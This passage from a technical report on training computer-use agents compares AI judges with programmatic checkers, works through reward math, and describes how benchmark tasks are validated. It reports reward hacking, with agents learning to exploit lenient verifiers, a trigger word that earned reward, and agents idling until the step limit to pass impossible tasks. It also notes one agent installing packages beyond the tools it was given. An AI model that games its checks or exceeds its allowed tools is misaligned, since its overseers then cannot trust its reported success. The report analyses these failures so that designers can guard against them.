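Rosset and colleagues tested the judges on two sets of web rollouts from the same small agent. Their own annotators labelled the 140 rollouts in the first set, and at least two outside annotators labelled each of the 106 in the second. The table compares the judges' verdicts with the human labels on whether the user's goal was met. Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

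| Judge and model | First set: failures accepted | First set: successes rejected | First set: κ | Second set: failures accepted | Second set: successes rejected | Second set: κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 28% | 18% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
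| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

The Universal Verifier was clearly the best of these judges, but the claim that it reduces false positives to near zero rests on a 1 percent rate measured on the rollouts that Rosset and colleagues used while developing it. The 8 percent rate on the second set is probably a better guide to new tasks. At that rate, if 10 percent of rollouts succeeded, about half of the judge's positive verdicts would be wrong. The judge also rejected nearly a third of the successes in each set.

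Rosset and colleagues attribute the advantage to the judge's design rather than its model. The table supports this for overall agreement, where the older judges remained well behind even when they used GPT-5.2. But the model has a large effect on false positives. Switching WebVoyager's judge from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 cut them from 45 to 10 percent in the first set, though the judge also rejected many more successes.

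The Universal Verifier also reportedly agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other (κ of 0.53 to 0.57 between people), but this depends on which human labels are used. In a separate analysis, its agreement with outside annotators was 0.39 before they saw its verdict and reasoning, and 0.63 afterwards. The annotators changed about 17 percent of their verdicts, nearly all from success to failure. They may have recognized failures they had missed, or they may have deferred to a detailed argument, and the study can't separate the two.

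People can also disagree about what success means. Under the Universal Verifier's guidelines, users would usually accept a restaurant table booked through a different site from the one they named, but wouldn't accept an extra warranty with a purchase. OSReward's annotators failed an agent that gave the right answer without finding or confirming it in the environment. Rosset and colleagues applied their own guidelines to 30 rollouts that experts had labelled successful for an older benchmark, and considered eight failures.

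Such differences can greatly change a benchmark result. One small agent had a success rate of 74.6 percent under WebVoyager's own judge and 37.9 percent under the Universal Verifier.

### Several agents as one judge

OS-Themis divides judging among four agents. A selector picks out the steps that the task depends on, called milestones. If the task is to take a photo, these could be reaching the camera preview and pressing the shutter. A verifier examines the screens before and after each milestone and decides whether the GUI agent achieved it. A reviewer then looks for missing milestones and weak evidence, and can send the list back for revision. The last agent reads the whole exchange and gives the verdict.

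Li and colleagues designed OS-Themis this way because a long rollout contains many small successes that can hide the one failure that matters. They tested it on 1,409 rollouts from five benchmarks, about half of them successful, using the benchmarks' own checkers as the reference. With Qwen3-VL-235B as the model for all four agents, 92.8 percent of OS-Themis's positive verdicts were correct, and it accepted 82.3 percent of the successful rollouts. With the same model, ZeroGUI, a 2025 method whose judge used only the last two screenshots in this test, was correct in 85.5 percent of its positive verdicts and accepted 70.9 percent of the successful rollouts.

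These figures imply that OS-Themis accepted about 6 percent of the failures as successes and ZeroGUI about 12 percent. If only 10 percent of rollouts succeeded, about 41 percent of OS-Themis's positive verdicts would be wrong, compared with 60 percent of ZeroGUI's.

The reviewer mainly makes the judge stricter. Without it, OS-Themis accepted 88.4 percent of the successes, but only 85.7 percent of its positive verdicts were correct. Li and colleagues prefer the stricter version for training because a false positive reinforces wrong behaviour. Removing the final agent and requiring every milestone to pass made the judge accept only 5 percent of the successes. Agents often correct their mistakes, so they can fail a milestone and still complete the task.

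### Judges that use the computer

A judge can also look for the missing evidence itself. For example, after the agent has bought a book, the judge could open the order page and check that the book is there. In ProRe, an earlier system of this kind, one model decides what to check and a second one operates the device to find out. Cui and colleagues argue that ProRe relies too much on this probing, even when the screenshots already contain the answer.

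Their own system, VAGEN, looks for evidence in three stages, starting with the one that takes the least work. The judge first reads the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. If these aren't enough to decide, it retrieves earlier screenshots. If it still can't decide, it runs commands or clicks through the application. The summary leaves out the agent's plans so that mistaken assumptions in them don't influence the verdict.

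The approach assumes that checking a task is easier than doing it. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, the agent completed 55.9 percent of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, while the judge was right 83.1 percent of the time and took fewer steps. On AndroidWorld, the figures were 62.1 and 93.1 percent. Cui and colleagues take these results as confirmation, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable. A judge has only two possible answers, and one that accepted every rollout from an agent with these success rates would be right more than half the time.

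*VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026; not the CUA-Gym team) trains the judge to decide what to check and when to stop. The judge writes three to five criteria and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. It can send unresolved criteria to a second model, the probe, up to twice. Each time, the probe inspects the application for up to 15 steps and reports back.

The choice of what to check can make a big difference to whether a judge reaches a verdict. One task required notes on every slide in a presentation. An untrained GPT-5.4 judge asked the probe to compare the slides one by one and never reached a verdict. The trained judge asked it to look for a slide without notes, and a single one was enough to establish failure.

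The judge trains by reinforcement learning, with a checker's verdict as the correct answer. The reward for a correct verdict is 1.0 without probing and 0.7 with it. The reward for a wrong verdict is −0.7 without probing and −0.3 with it, and failing to reach a verdict gives −1.0. If the judge has a 70 percent chance of being right from the screenshots alone, its expected reward without probing is 0.7 × 1.0 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.49, so probing is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct verdict above 79 percent. If the chance from the screenshots alone is above about 82 percent, probing lowers the expected reward even when it guarantees a correct verdict.

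VeriCUA's training method compares the rewards of verdicts on different rollouts, whereas GRPO would compare several verdicts on the same rollout. The judge gets only one attempt at each end state because the probe's clicks may change that state, and running the agent again might not reproduce it.

The table shows how often several judges agreed with the benchmarks' checkers on 414 desktop, 100 mobile and 100 web rollouts. VeriCUA was trained only on desktop tasks. "4B" refers to a small model with 4 billion parameters.

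| Judge | OSWorld, desktop (%) | MobileWorld, phone (%) | WebArena-Verified, web (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiRL, 4B | 63.7 | 68.3 | 57.8 |
| ZeroGUI, 4B | 71.5 | 73.0 | 51.0 |
| VAGEN, 4B | 65.3 | 70.3 | 56.3 |
| VeriCUA without training, 4B | 73.7 | 73.5 | 61.5 |
| VeriCUA without training, GPT-5.4 | 81.9 | 64.0 | 58.5 |
| VeriCUA after training, 4B | 82.0 | 77.5 | 62.8 |

Wang and colleagues conclude from these results that a good verification strategy matters more than a large model. Training helped the small model, especially on the desktop. They also observe that untrained judges of all sizes reach about the same average, but results varied widely by platform. GPT-5.4 beat the untrained 4B model by eight points on the desktop and trailed it by more than nine on the phone. On desktop tasks, the trained judge only matched GPT-5.4, although the probe processed less than half as much text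 and image data for it as for GPT-5.4 with examples in its prompt. None of the judges did well on the web.

Being able to probe the environment twice raised the trained judge's agreement with the checkers on desktop rollouts from 74.1 percent to 82.0 percent. However, the test may be easier than judging rollouts in real training, because it includes only those that ended with the same verdict in six repetitions and so leaves out the most unpredictable tasks.

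### Do better judges train better agents?

Li et al. and the VeriCUA team each trained agents, changing only the judge between runs. Both used ZeroGUI as a baseline. The AndroidWorld figures are the percentage of tasks completed, and the OSWorld figures are the percentage of 280 tasks completed at least once in four attempts.

| Source of the reward | AndroidWorld, 4B agent | AndroidWorld, 8B agent | OSWorld, 4B agent |
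|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.3 | 47.6 | 43.9 |
| ZeroGUI | 46.1 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| OS-Themis | 51.3 | 54.7 | – |
| VeriCUA without training | – | – | 45.7 |
| VeriCUA after training | – | – | 47.1 |

The more accurate judge produced the better agent every time, but the differences were small. The 8B agent trained with OS-Themis completed three or four more of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks than the one trained with ZeroGUI. Rawles and colleagues found that changing the seed alone can shift an agent's result on this benchmark by about eight tasks. On OSWorld, the agent trained with VeriCUA completed 132 tasks, compared with 127 for the one trained with ZeroGUI and 123 for the untrained agent. The strongest result came from a longer run with OS-Themis on 1,024 tasks, which raised the 4B agent to 55.6 percent on AndroidWorld, but Li and colleagues didn't repeat that run with another judge.

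A separate experiment shows more clearly that training on unfiltered failures can harm agents. Li and colleagues collected 15,110 rollouts. Training two agents to imitate all of them made the agents worse, while training them to imitate only the rollouts that OS-Themis accepted improved them by 6.9 and 5.0 points.

Probing can account for only a small part of VeriCUA's training gain, because the judge probed in only 4.3 percent of its decisions while the agent was learning. The judge agreed with the checkers 81.4 percent of the time and rejected few successes, so most of its errors must have been failures that it accepted. A judge trained to look for evidence therefore still seems to be lenient, as Sun and colleagues found ordinary judges to be. Perhaps the judge had learned to be confident too early, which the lower reward for probing would encourage.

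### Judges or checkers?

Supporters of judges argue that checkers take too much work to write and check too little. Each task needs its own checker, which reads only the state its designer thought to include. The expenses checker would miss a deleted sheet, which a judge might notice on the screen. A judge is also more likely than a golden file comparison to accept a good result reached by an unexpected route. The Universal Verifier took an expert three weeks and about 5,000 lines of code and prompts to build, but it can then judge any number of web tasks.

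Checkers are precise about the data they do read. A checker that opens a workbook reads the actual value in cell B12, regardless of whether the agent claims to have finished. It costs almost nothing to run and returns the same verdict every time. After repairs, the OpenComputer checkers agreed with human reviewers on 94 percent of tasks, which is higher than any judge's result on OSReward, though the tasks were different.

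When a judge and a checker disagree, either may be wrong, so their agreement rate doesn't directly measure the judge's accuracy. Sun and colleagues found that the best judges agreed with the checkers of existing benchmarks almost 90 percent of the time on phones, a few points less on the web, and about three quarters of the time on the desktop. Desktop programs keep more of their state off the screen, which makes rollouts harder to judge, but OSWorld's checkers also contain errors. Sun and colleagues think the judges' true accuracy is probably somewhat higher than these agreement rates.

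Checker and judge errors also affect training differently. A faulty checker repeats its mistake in every rollout of one task, so a designer who finds it can repair or drop that task. A lenient judge makes mistakes across the whole training set, so removing one task does not solve the problem. An agent may also learn to produce rollouts that the judge wrongly accepts.

It therefore makes sense to use a checker wherever a program can read the result and a judge elsewhere, as *OSWORLD 2.0* does. On live websites, a judge is often the only option. It is still unclear how much worse an agent performs when trained with a judge instead of a checker, because neither the OS-Themis nor the VeriCUA experiments included an agent trained with checkers. Cao and colleagues did compare the two methods in their copies of WeChat mini-apps, and the agents' results differed by only one task.

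## How does a success check become a learning signal?

Once a checker or judge has scored a group of rollouts, the training algorithm has to decide how strongly to reinforce or discourage each one. GRPO does this with a number called the advantage. The version given earlier subtracts the group's average reward from the rollout's own reward, and the usual version also divides by the spread of the rewards:

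Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Every action in the rollout gets the same advantage, so the update reinforces all of them if it is positive and discourages all of them if it is negative. Wang and colleagues trained the CUA-Gym agents with a variant called GSPO, which uses the same formula for the advantage.

### Eight attempts at the expenses task

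Suppose an agent attempts the expenses task eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58.

Suppose one of the six failures exported the sheet without adding the total, but the verifier accepted it. With three rewarded rollouts, the mean reward rises to 0.375 and the standard deviation to 0.484.

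| Rollouts | Advantage with correct verdicts | Advantage with one false positive |
|---|---|---|
| Two that did the task | +1.73 | +1.29 |
| One that exported the sheet without the total | −0.58 | +1.29 |
| Five other failures | −0.58 | −0.77 |

The update now reinforces skipping the total as strongly as adding it. It reinforces the two real successes about a quarter less than before and discourages the other five failures more, even though some of those five may have entered the right formula and then made a mistake in the export dialog.

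If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The agent then learns nothing from the group, although it took as long to run as any other. If the rollouts are independent and the agent succeeds with probability p, all G rollouts in a group earn the same reward with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ.

| Agent's success rate on the task | Uniform groups, 8 rollouts | Uniform groups, 16 rollouts |
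|---|---|---|
| 2% or 98% | 85% | 72% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% |
| 25% or 75% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 1% | under 0.1% |

A task's specification should therefore include its difficulty, along with the initial state and the success criterion. Difficulty depends on the agent, so a task that is too hard at the start of training can become useful and then too easy.

False positives do the most damage on tasks that are too hard for the agent. If all eight rollouts in a group fail, the group would normally leave the policy unchanged. But if the verifier accepts one of them, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight. A verifier that accepts 10 percent of failures would make at least one such mistake in 57 percent of all-failure groups.

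### Errors that weaken the signal and errors that redirect it

Let a be the share of failures that the verifier accepts, b the share of successes that it rejects, and p the agent's true success rate. A success then earns 1 − b on average and a failure earns a, so the expected reward is

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + p(1 − a − b)

The first term, a, is the same however well the agent does, and subtracting the group mean removes it. The true success rate is multiplied by J = 1 − a − b, so if J is 0.8, raising the success rate by ten percentage points raises the expected reward by 0.08 instead of 0.10. As long as J is above zero, the agent still gets more reward on average by succeeding more often. At zero, the verdicts carry no information about success, and below zero, the agent gets more reward on average by failing more often.

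This explains how agents can learn from judges as unreliable as those in the previous section. The best judge in OSReward has a J of about 0.8, even though half of its positive verdicts would be wrong if only 10 percent of rollouts succeeded.

The derivation assumes that errors depend only on whether the agent did the task. Suppose instead that the verifier's only error is to accept every sheet exported without the total. If the agent does the task in 10 percent of rollouts and takes this shortcut in 2 percent, the verifier accepts only 2.2 percent of failures. But the expected reward is the sum of the shares of rollouts in which the agent does the task and takes the shortcut, so a low error rate at the start of training does not prevent the agent from raising the reward to 1 by taking the shortcut every time.

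*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that whether the policy can exploit a verifier's error matters more than how often the error occurs. In one experiment, models trained on arithmetic with a verifier that wrongly rewarded the word "python" solved 0.6 percent of problems at the first attempt, compared with 85.6 percent with a correct verifier. When another trigger earned the reward only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it.

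### What normalization changes

The factor J is exact if the algorithm only subtracts the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the result, because verifier errors also change the spread of the rewards. In a large group, the verifier accepts a share q = a + pJ of the rollouts, so σ = √(q(1 − q)), and the average advantages of successes and failures differ by J/σ. The next table shows how much of the error-free difference remains for three verifiers with J = 0.8.

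| Verifier | 10% of rollouts succeed | 50% succeed | 90% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 20% of failures, rejects no successes | 53% | 82% | 88% |
| Accepts 10% of failures, rejects 10% of successes | 62% | 80% | 62% |
| Accepts no failures, rejects 20% of successes | 88% | 82% | 53% |

False positives weaken the signal much more than false negatives do on hard tasks, and the reverse is true on easy tasks. The percentages are only approximate for groups of eight or sixteen, because the means and standard deviations of such small groups vary by chance.

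*Rate or Fate?* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a study of programming tasks, fits this pattern. The study trained a small model using groups of eight and different rates of artificial verifier errors. The model solved 20.8 percent of problems after training with correct verdicts. With J at 0.3, it solved 16.0 percent when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 percent when most were false positives. Most of these problems were hard for the model, so the table would predict a difference in this direction.

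It also matters whether errors affect single rollouts or whole groups. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, injected errors while training models to write Python. If an error reverses every verdict in a group, all the advantages change sign. When this happens with probability e, each rollout's average advantage is multiplied by 1 − 2e. Reversing the verdicts for 10 percent of groups lowered one model's best test score from 0.900 to 0.891, but reversing them for 10 percent of individual rollouts lowered it to 0.864. They ran the second condition only twice, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Their artificial errors also changed each time a task came up, unlike those of a faulty checker.

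The simple scaling also fails because of clipping, which limits how much an update can change a rollout's probability and works differently for positive and negative advantages. The model matters as well. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which one model coped with reversed verdicts on 40 percent of questions, while another collapsed at 30 percent, even though J is still 0.4 at that rate.

If the verifier's error rates are known, a program can correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) replaces the reward r with (r − a) / (1 − a − b), where a is the false positive rate and b is the false negative rate. On average, this equals the true reward. With a at 0.1 and b at 0.2, an accepted rollout counts as 1.29 and a rejected one as −0.14. In tests on mathematics, the correction brought results close to those of training with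 correct verdicts. Applying it before the normalization above would have no effect, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the deviation cancels it. The correction also can't remove an error tied to a particular behaviour. None of these experiments used GUI agents.

### Should a judge be strict?

In an appendix, Li and colleagues use the same derivation as above to defend the strictness of their judge, OS-Themis. They write ρ for the share of successes it accepts and α for the share of failures it accepts. The expected reward is then α + (ρ − α)p, and the strength of the signal depends on the margin ρ − α, which equals J.

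Suppose making a judge stricter lowers ρ, the share of successes it accepts, by δ and α, the share of failures it accepts, by Δ. Precision, the share of positive verdicts that are correct, rises if ρΔ > αδ. The margin, ρ − α, rises only if Δ > δ, which is harder to satisfy because α is smaller than ρ. A judge can therefore become more precise while its signal gets weaker. For example, if 10 percent of rollouts succeed and a judge goes from accepting 90 percent of successes and 10 percent of failures to accepting 70 and 5 percent, precision rises from 50 to 61 percent, but the margin falls from 0.80 to 0.65. The appendix gives both conditions, but its derivation supports a wide margin rather than precision as such.

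OS-Themis passes both tests. Its reviewer lowers the share of successes accepted by about six points, and its precision figures imply that it lowers the share of failures accepted by about eight, so the margin rises slightly, from 0.74 to 0.76. The argument for the reviewer is stronger when normalization is taken into account than the one in the appendix. On tasks where 10 percent of rollouts succeed, J/σ gives a signal 23 percent stronger with the reviewer than without it.

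The training runs include a rough test of whether a stricter judge helps. On phone rollouts, OS-Themis with an 8B model accepted 78.6 percent of successes and, by the same calculation, about 7 percent of failures. ZeroGUI, the rival judge, used a much larger model and accepted 89.8 percent of successes and about 26 percent of failures. Agents trained with the stricter judge did better on AndroidWorld, by about six tasks out of 116 for the smaller agent and two for the larger. Both precision and the margin would predict this result, so it can't show which matters more. A change of seed could also produce differences of this size.

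Agents can learn to repeat a false positive, which is a stronger reason to make the success check strict. A designer should probably accept a somewhat narrower margin to remove a false positive that an agent can trigger at will.

### Getting a signal from hard tasks

The simplest remedy for uniform groups is to choose tasks of suitable difficulty. In *ARPO*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) ran the UI-TARS-1.5 agent 16 times on each OSWorld task and kept 128 tasks that it completed at least once. Training on these gave higher rewards and more variation within groups than training on the full set.

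This kind of selection excludes the tasks furthest beyond the agent's current ability, but it can let in broken ones. If a verifier accepts 1 percent of failures, a task that the agent can never do has a 15 percent chance of passing the filter. Wang and colleagues used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to remove tasks that seemed unsolvable and reduce the number of trivial ones. A task of medium difficulty for Claude may still be impossible for the model in training, so they had their models imitate 3,578 of Claude's successful rollouts before reinforcement learning.

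**Replay** reuses an agent's earlier successes. ARPO stores successful rollouts for each task. If all eight new attempts fail, it replaces one of them with a stored success, which then gets an advantage of +2.65. If a false positive is stored, it gets this maximum advantage each time it is replayed, until newer successes push it out of storage.

UI-TARS-1.5 completed 23.5 percent of OSWorld tasks before training, 26.0 percent after ordinary GRPO and 29.9 percent after ARPO. Another comparison in the same paper lists 27.3 percent for ARPO, so ARPO's replay may have added between 1.3 and 3.9 points. These scores include the tasks used for training. In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues trained on 32 of the 128 tasks and tested on both those and the other 96.

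| Agent | 32 training tasks (%) | 96 other tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.8 | 55.2 |
| GRPO | 68.8 | 52.1 |
| ARPO | 81.3 | 56.3 |

On the tasks it hadn't practised on, the agent trained with ARPO solved about one more than the original agent did. It had mostly learned the specific tasks it practised on.

**Partial credit** makes rewards within a group more likely to differ, as in the InfiniteWeb experiment above, but normalization then removes the size of the credit. Suppose none of eight rollouts completes the expenses task, but four type the total by hand, export the sheet and earn 0.5. Their advantage is +1, and it would be the same if they had earned 0.05 or full reward. An easy first step therefore gets as much reinforcement as finishing the task would, as long as no rollout in the group does better.

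That is useful if the step leads towards the rest of the task. But if the agent learns to type the number every time, all eight rollouts will earn 0.5 and the signal will disappear. The agent will then improve only if it happens to try a formula.

**Step-level rewards** are meant to credit the actions that helped. Tang and colleagues give the example of two successful rollouts, one with four steps and one with eight. GRPO gives both the same reward, so it can't favour the more efficient one. Their framework, ClawGUI, includes the algorithm GiGPO, which also compares actions taken from the same intermediate state in different rollouts. It discounts later rewards, so at 0.9 per step the first action would be worth 0.73 in the short rollout and 0.48 in the long one. GiGPO can compare actions this way only when states recur, which is another reason to start all rollouts identically.

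ClawGUI also has an AI judge assess whether each action helped, using the screenshots before and after the action and the list of earlier actions. A small phone agent completed 11.1 percent of 117 test tasks before training, 14.5 percent after training with GRPO and a binary reward, and 17.1 percent when trained instead with GiGPO and step-level rewards. The last two results differ by only three tasks, and Tang and colleagues changed both the algorithm and the reward, so the comparison is weak evidence for their conclusion that step-level rewards help.

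Step-level rewards also give the judge many more chances to be wrong, up to 50 per rollout if it judges every action. An agent could learn to take actions that look useful without finishing the task, especially if the step rewards are large compared with the reward for success.

### Limits are incentives too

A step budget affects the reward even though it isn't part of the success criterion. According to Wang and colleagues, the CUA-Gym agents tend to put several actions into one turn because of pressure from the budget.

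The agents combined actions when the results were predictable, such as opening the File menu, clicking Export and choosing PDF in a single turn. They kept actions separate when they had to wait for the network or read a dialog, because an agent that acts without looking can click on the wrong thing. Once every rollout finishes in time, the budget no longer gives agents a reason to combine actions, which may be why the number of actions per turn levelled off.

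The stopping rule can reward the wrong behaviour. An agent passes OSWorld's 30 impossible tasks by choosing FAIL. Lu and colleagues noticed that earlier work had replaced the last action with FAIL whenever an agent reached the step limit, so an agent could pass an impossible task by acting aimlessly until it ran out of steps. Without the replacement, UI-TARS-1.5's score fell from 23.5 to 18.2 percent, a drop of about 20 tasks. If a training program used the same rule, it would teach agents to waste time on impossible tasks.

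### The CUA-Gym training results

CUA-Gym is the largest test so far in this report of using program-written checks as a training signal. Training raised the smaller of its two models from 54.5 to 62.1 percent on OSWorld-Verified and the larger from 62.2 to 72.6 percent. The trained smaller model scored only 0.1 points below the untrained larger one, which has about ten times as many parameters.

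The improvement seems to come from reinforcement learning rather than from imitating Claude. In a separate set of runs, the smaller model scored about 53 percent after the imitation stage, slightly below its original score. Wang and colleagues then trained it with reinforcement learning on about 1,400, 3,000 or 12,000 tasks, using the same settings. The run with 12,000 tasks reached the highest score and was still improving at the end, while the other two levelled off closer to 53 percent.

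One likely reason is repetition. Over 1,000 updates of 2,048 rollouts, an agent would attempt each task about 1,460 times with the smallest set and 170 times with the largest. The smallest set therefore probably runs out of useful groups sooner, and the agent may learn task-specific details that don't help elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues also report that training rewards and OSWorld-Verified scores rose together, which they take as a sign that the rewards were reliable. If the agents had mainly been exploiting errors in the checkers, training rewards should have risen without a matching improvement in test scores. Some exploitation could still have occurred alongside real learning.

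Each model's result comes from a single seed, but chance alone is unlikely to explain gains as large as 7.6 and 10.4 points, especially since both models improved. The comparison of 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks is less certain, and repeating it with new seeds would show how much of the difference comes from the number of tasks.

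## How is a task tested before it is used for training?

CUA-Gym's training results suggest that most of its checkers worked, but a designer needs to find the faulty ones before training starts. Finding them is hard even in a small set made by hand. By the time OSWorld's builders released it in April 2024, two outside testers had tested each task and the set had gone through four rounds of repairs.

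By July 2025, users had reported about 300 further problems. About ten people spent roughly two months checking these reports and repairing the tasks, according to *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) by XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group behind the benchmark. The group found that "providing reliable rewards consumes more human resources than we imagined".

The repaired version still contains errors. Epoch AI audited it by having one reviewer check every task and a second check a random sample. The earlier estimate that about 10 percent of tasks have serious errors comes from this audit, so it describes the tasks after the repairs. In addition, about 10 percent of tasks depend on live internet data and can break later even if they work today.

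### Four kinds of error

Most of the faults in OSWorld fall into four groups.

| Kind of error | Example from OSWorld | Effect in training |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instruction | "Align the first textbox" could mean moving the box or the text inside it | The reward depends on guessing what the designer meant |
| Broken start | The setup script moves the cursor before the document has opened | The agent fails whatever it does |
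| Checker too lax | Any lower zoom level counts as zooming out "a little bit" | Bad work earns reward |
| Checker too strict | A correct formula fails because it differs from the expected one | Good work earns nothing |

Reviewers can disagree about whether an instruction is ambiguous. One of Epoch AI's two reviewers thought the textbox task could not be fixed, while the other guessed the intended meaning correctly. The reviewers noticed that people who knew the conventions for slides, images or code found fewer instructions ambiguous, so a single expert reviewer may overlook a real problem. Other instructions have no sensible reading, such as one that refers to an "IMDB Top 30 list" that neither reviewer could find.

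Timing often causes broken starts. One task asks the agent to paste a screenshot "where my cursor is located", and the setup script presses the down arrow eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line. If the word processor is still loading, the cursor ends up somewhere else. XLANG Lab fixed this by making the script wait until the file is open. On new cloud machines, LibreOffice could take a minute to start for the first time. Google Drive, which hosted the task files, also blocked all downloads whenever too many people requested them. Faults like these may never appear when one person tests a task on one computer, but they are likely when a training program starts the task on hundreds of machines.

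A checker is too strict when its author thought of only one way to do the task. In one OSWorld task, the agent has to set the first two paragraphs of a document to double spacing, and it can reasonably double-space the empty line between them or leave it as it is. Agents also completed some tasks that the designers had marked as impossible. They found a VS Code extension or used a second application, and the old checkers gave them a score of zero.

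Most of the faulty checkers that XLANG Lab gives as examples were too strict. This may be partly because companies have a reason to report a checker that wrongly fails their agent, but not one that wrongly passes it. Designers therefore can't rely on complaints to find lax checkers, which matter more than strict ones in training.

Changes to live websites can cause several of these errors. One site removed the export button that a task depended on, and others added CAPTCHAs or changed the page structure that a checker read. XLANG Lab switched some tasks to similar sites, moved booking dates further into the future and flagged the tasks most likely to break again. It mostly repaired checkers and left the instructions unchanged so that scores would stay comparable, although Epoch AI reports that the July update also changed most of the instructions. A designer of training tasks doesn't need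 to keep scores comparable with earlier ones, so they can rewrite an unclear instruction.

A task without any of these errors can still train the wrong skill. About 15 percent of OSWorld tasks need only a terminal, and in another 30 percent an agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and Python scripts. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install two Python packages to fill in a spreadsheet, even though its setup included no tool for running code. Testers therefore have to check how agents complete a task, as well as how often they succeed.

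### Two agents and five conditions

CUA-Gym has more than 30,000 tasks, so AI models and programs do nearly all the testing. First, an AI agent writes an instruction and a longer description called the context, which lists what must exist at the start, the expected result with exact values, and anything else the checker needs. Under its prompt, the agent should state a goal rather than a method and avoid tasks that take only one formula. The employee-number task breaks both rules, since it names the TEXT function and needs one formula copied down a column.

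A coordinating agent then starts two virtual machines. Another agent, the Generator, writes one script that builds the initial state and another that builds the golden state. It runs each script on its own machine. A separate agent, the Discriminator, writes the checker. The Discriminator receives the instruction and the context and can query the state of both machines, but it can't read the Generator's scripts.

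Wang and colleagues separate the two jobs because an agent that does both tends to write a checker that repeats the steps of its own script. For the expenses task, its script might enter `=SUM(B2:B11)` in B12. Its checker would then probably look for that exact text and reject other correct formulas.

A task passes this stage if it meets five conditions:

1. The script for the initial state runs without an error.
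2. The script for the golden state runs without an error.
3. The checker returns 1 on the golden state.
4. The checker returns 0 on the initial state.
5. A scan of the checker's code finds no forbidden pattern.

If a condition fails, the Discriminator writes a review and the Generator revises its scripts. The system drops the task after five failed rounds. According to Wang and colleagues, a task that fails this many times usually has an ambiguous or impossible instruction, which revising the scripts would not fix.

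In one task, the agent has to store an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario in a workbook, each with five values. The Generator's first golden state contained the pessimistic values in both scenarios. The checker scored it 0.65, so the third condition failed, and the review identified the wrong values. The Generator corrected them, and the task passed in the second round.

In this case the checker correctly exposed an error in the golden state. If the checker is wrong instead, the loop could make a correct golden state incorrect, because the Generator is prompted to change the golden state to match the checker. The two agents also share the context, so an incorrect value in it affects both. Both use Claude Sonnet 4.6, so they may also misread an instruction in the same way.

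### Rejected checkers

The scan for forbidden patterns rejects checkers that award credit without checking anything. These two examples resemble ones from early versions of the pipeline, when the Discriminator could still read the Generator's scripts.

```
# Rejected: nothing inspects the chart
chart_verified = True
if chart_verified:
    score += 0.5

# Rejected: an empty file would pass
if os.path.exists("/home/user/report.xlsx"):
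    score += 0.3
```

The scan also rejects functions that always return a good score, and those that award points after a comment such as "assume X is correct" without any code to test X.

A checker can give the same undeserved credit in a form that the scan doesn't recognize. The checker for the five-slide presentation opens the exported PDF and counts its pages, but awards at least 0.05 whatever the count. It still gives credit just because the file exists, as long as the file is a readable PDF.

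### A vote and trial rollouts

AI models from several families then vote on each task that passes the loop. Each model looks for problems such as inconsistencies, unclear wording and exploitable checks. It can keep the task, rewrite the instruction or reject the task, but it can't change the setup or the checker. This vote removed about 3,100 tasks.

It isn't clear how well these models can judge the checkers. Wang and colleagues write that each model receives the checker, but the prompt they print lists only the instruction and the two setups as input. A model that hasn't seen a checker has little basis for judging how it could be exploited.

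In the next stage, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts each remaining task several times. These trial rollouts test whether an agent can reach the golden state through the application's menus, which isn't guaranteed because a script built that state, often by writing directly to a file. The checker scores each rollout, and so does an AI judge that reads the final screenshot and a list of requirements.

| Scores in the trial rollouts | Likely meaning | Decision |
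|---|---|---|
| Checker and judge both give 0 every time | The task may be impossible | Remove it |
| Both give 1 on the first attempt | The task may be too easy | Keep only some tasks of this kind |
| Their average scores differ clearly | The checker may be too narrow, or the instruction incomplete | Send the checker back for revision, and drop the task if two revisions don't help |
| Their averages are similar and between 0 and 1 | The task is probably usable | Accept it |

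This stage removed another 1,278 tasks and left the final 32,112. Together, the vote and the trial rollouts removed about 12 percent of the roughly 36,500 tasks that had passed the loop.

That percentage doesn't measure how many faulty tasks remain. The 1,278 are tasks that were trivial for Claude or that it couldn't do, and Wang and colleagues don't report how often the checker and the judge disagreed. That rate would be a better measure of the checkers, but an imperfect one, because the judge is given only the last screenshot.

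Removing every task that Claude fails also throws away some that are valid but hard. To keep them, people interviewed by Barber and Denain suggested having another person do a "blind solve", attempting the task without seeing the solution. If that person succeeds, a pass rate of zero only means the agent isn't good enough yet.

Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 percent, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. But a single success is weak evidence that a task works, because the checker may have accepted a failure, so somebody should watch the passing rollouts when there are only one or two.

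### Why two correct endpoints don't validate a checker

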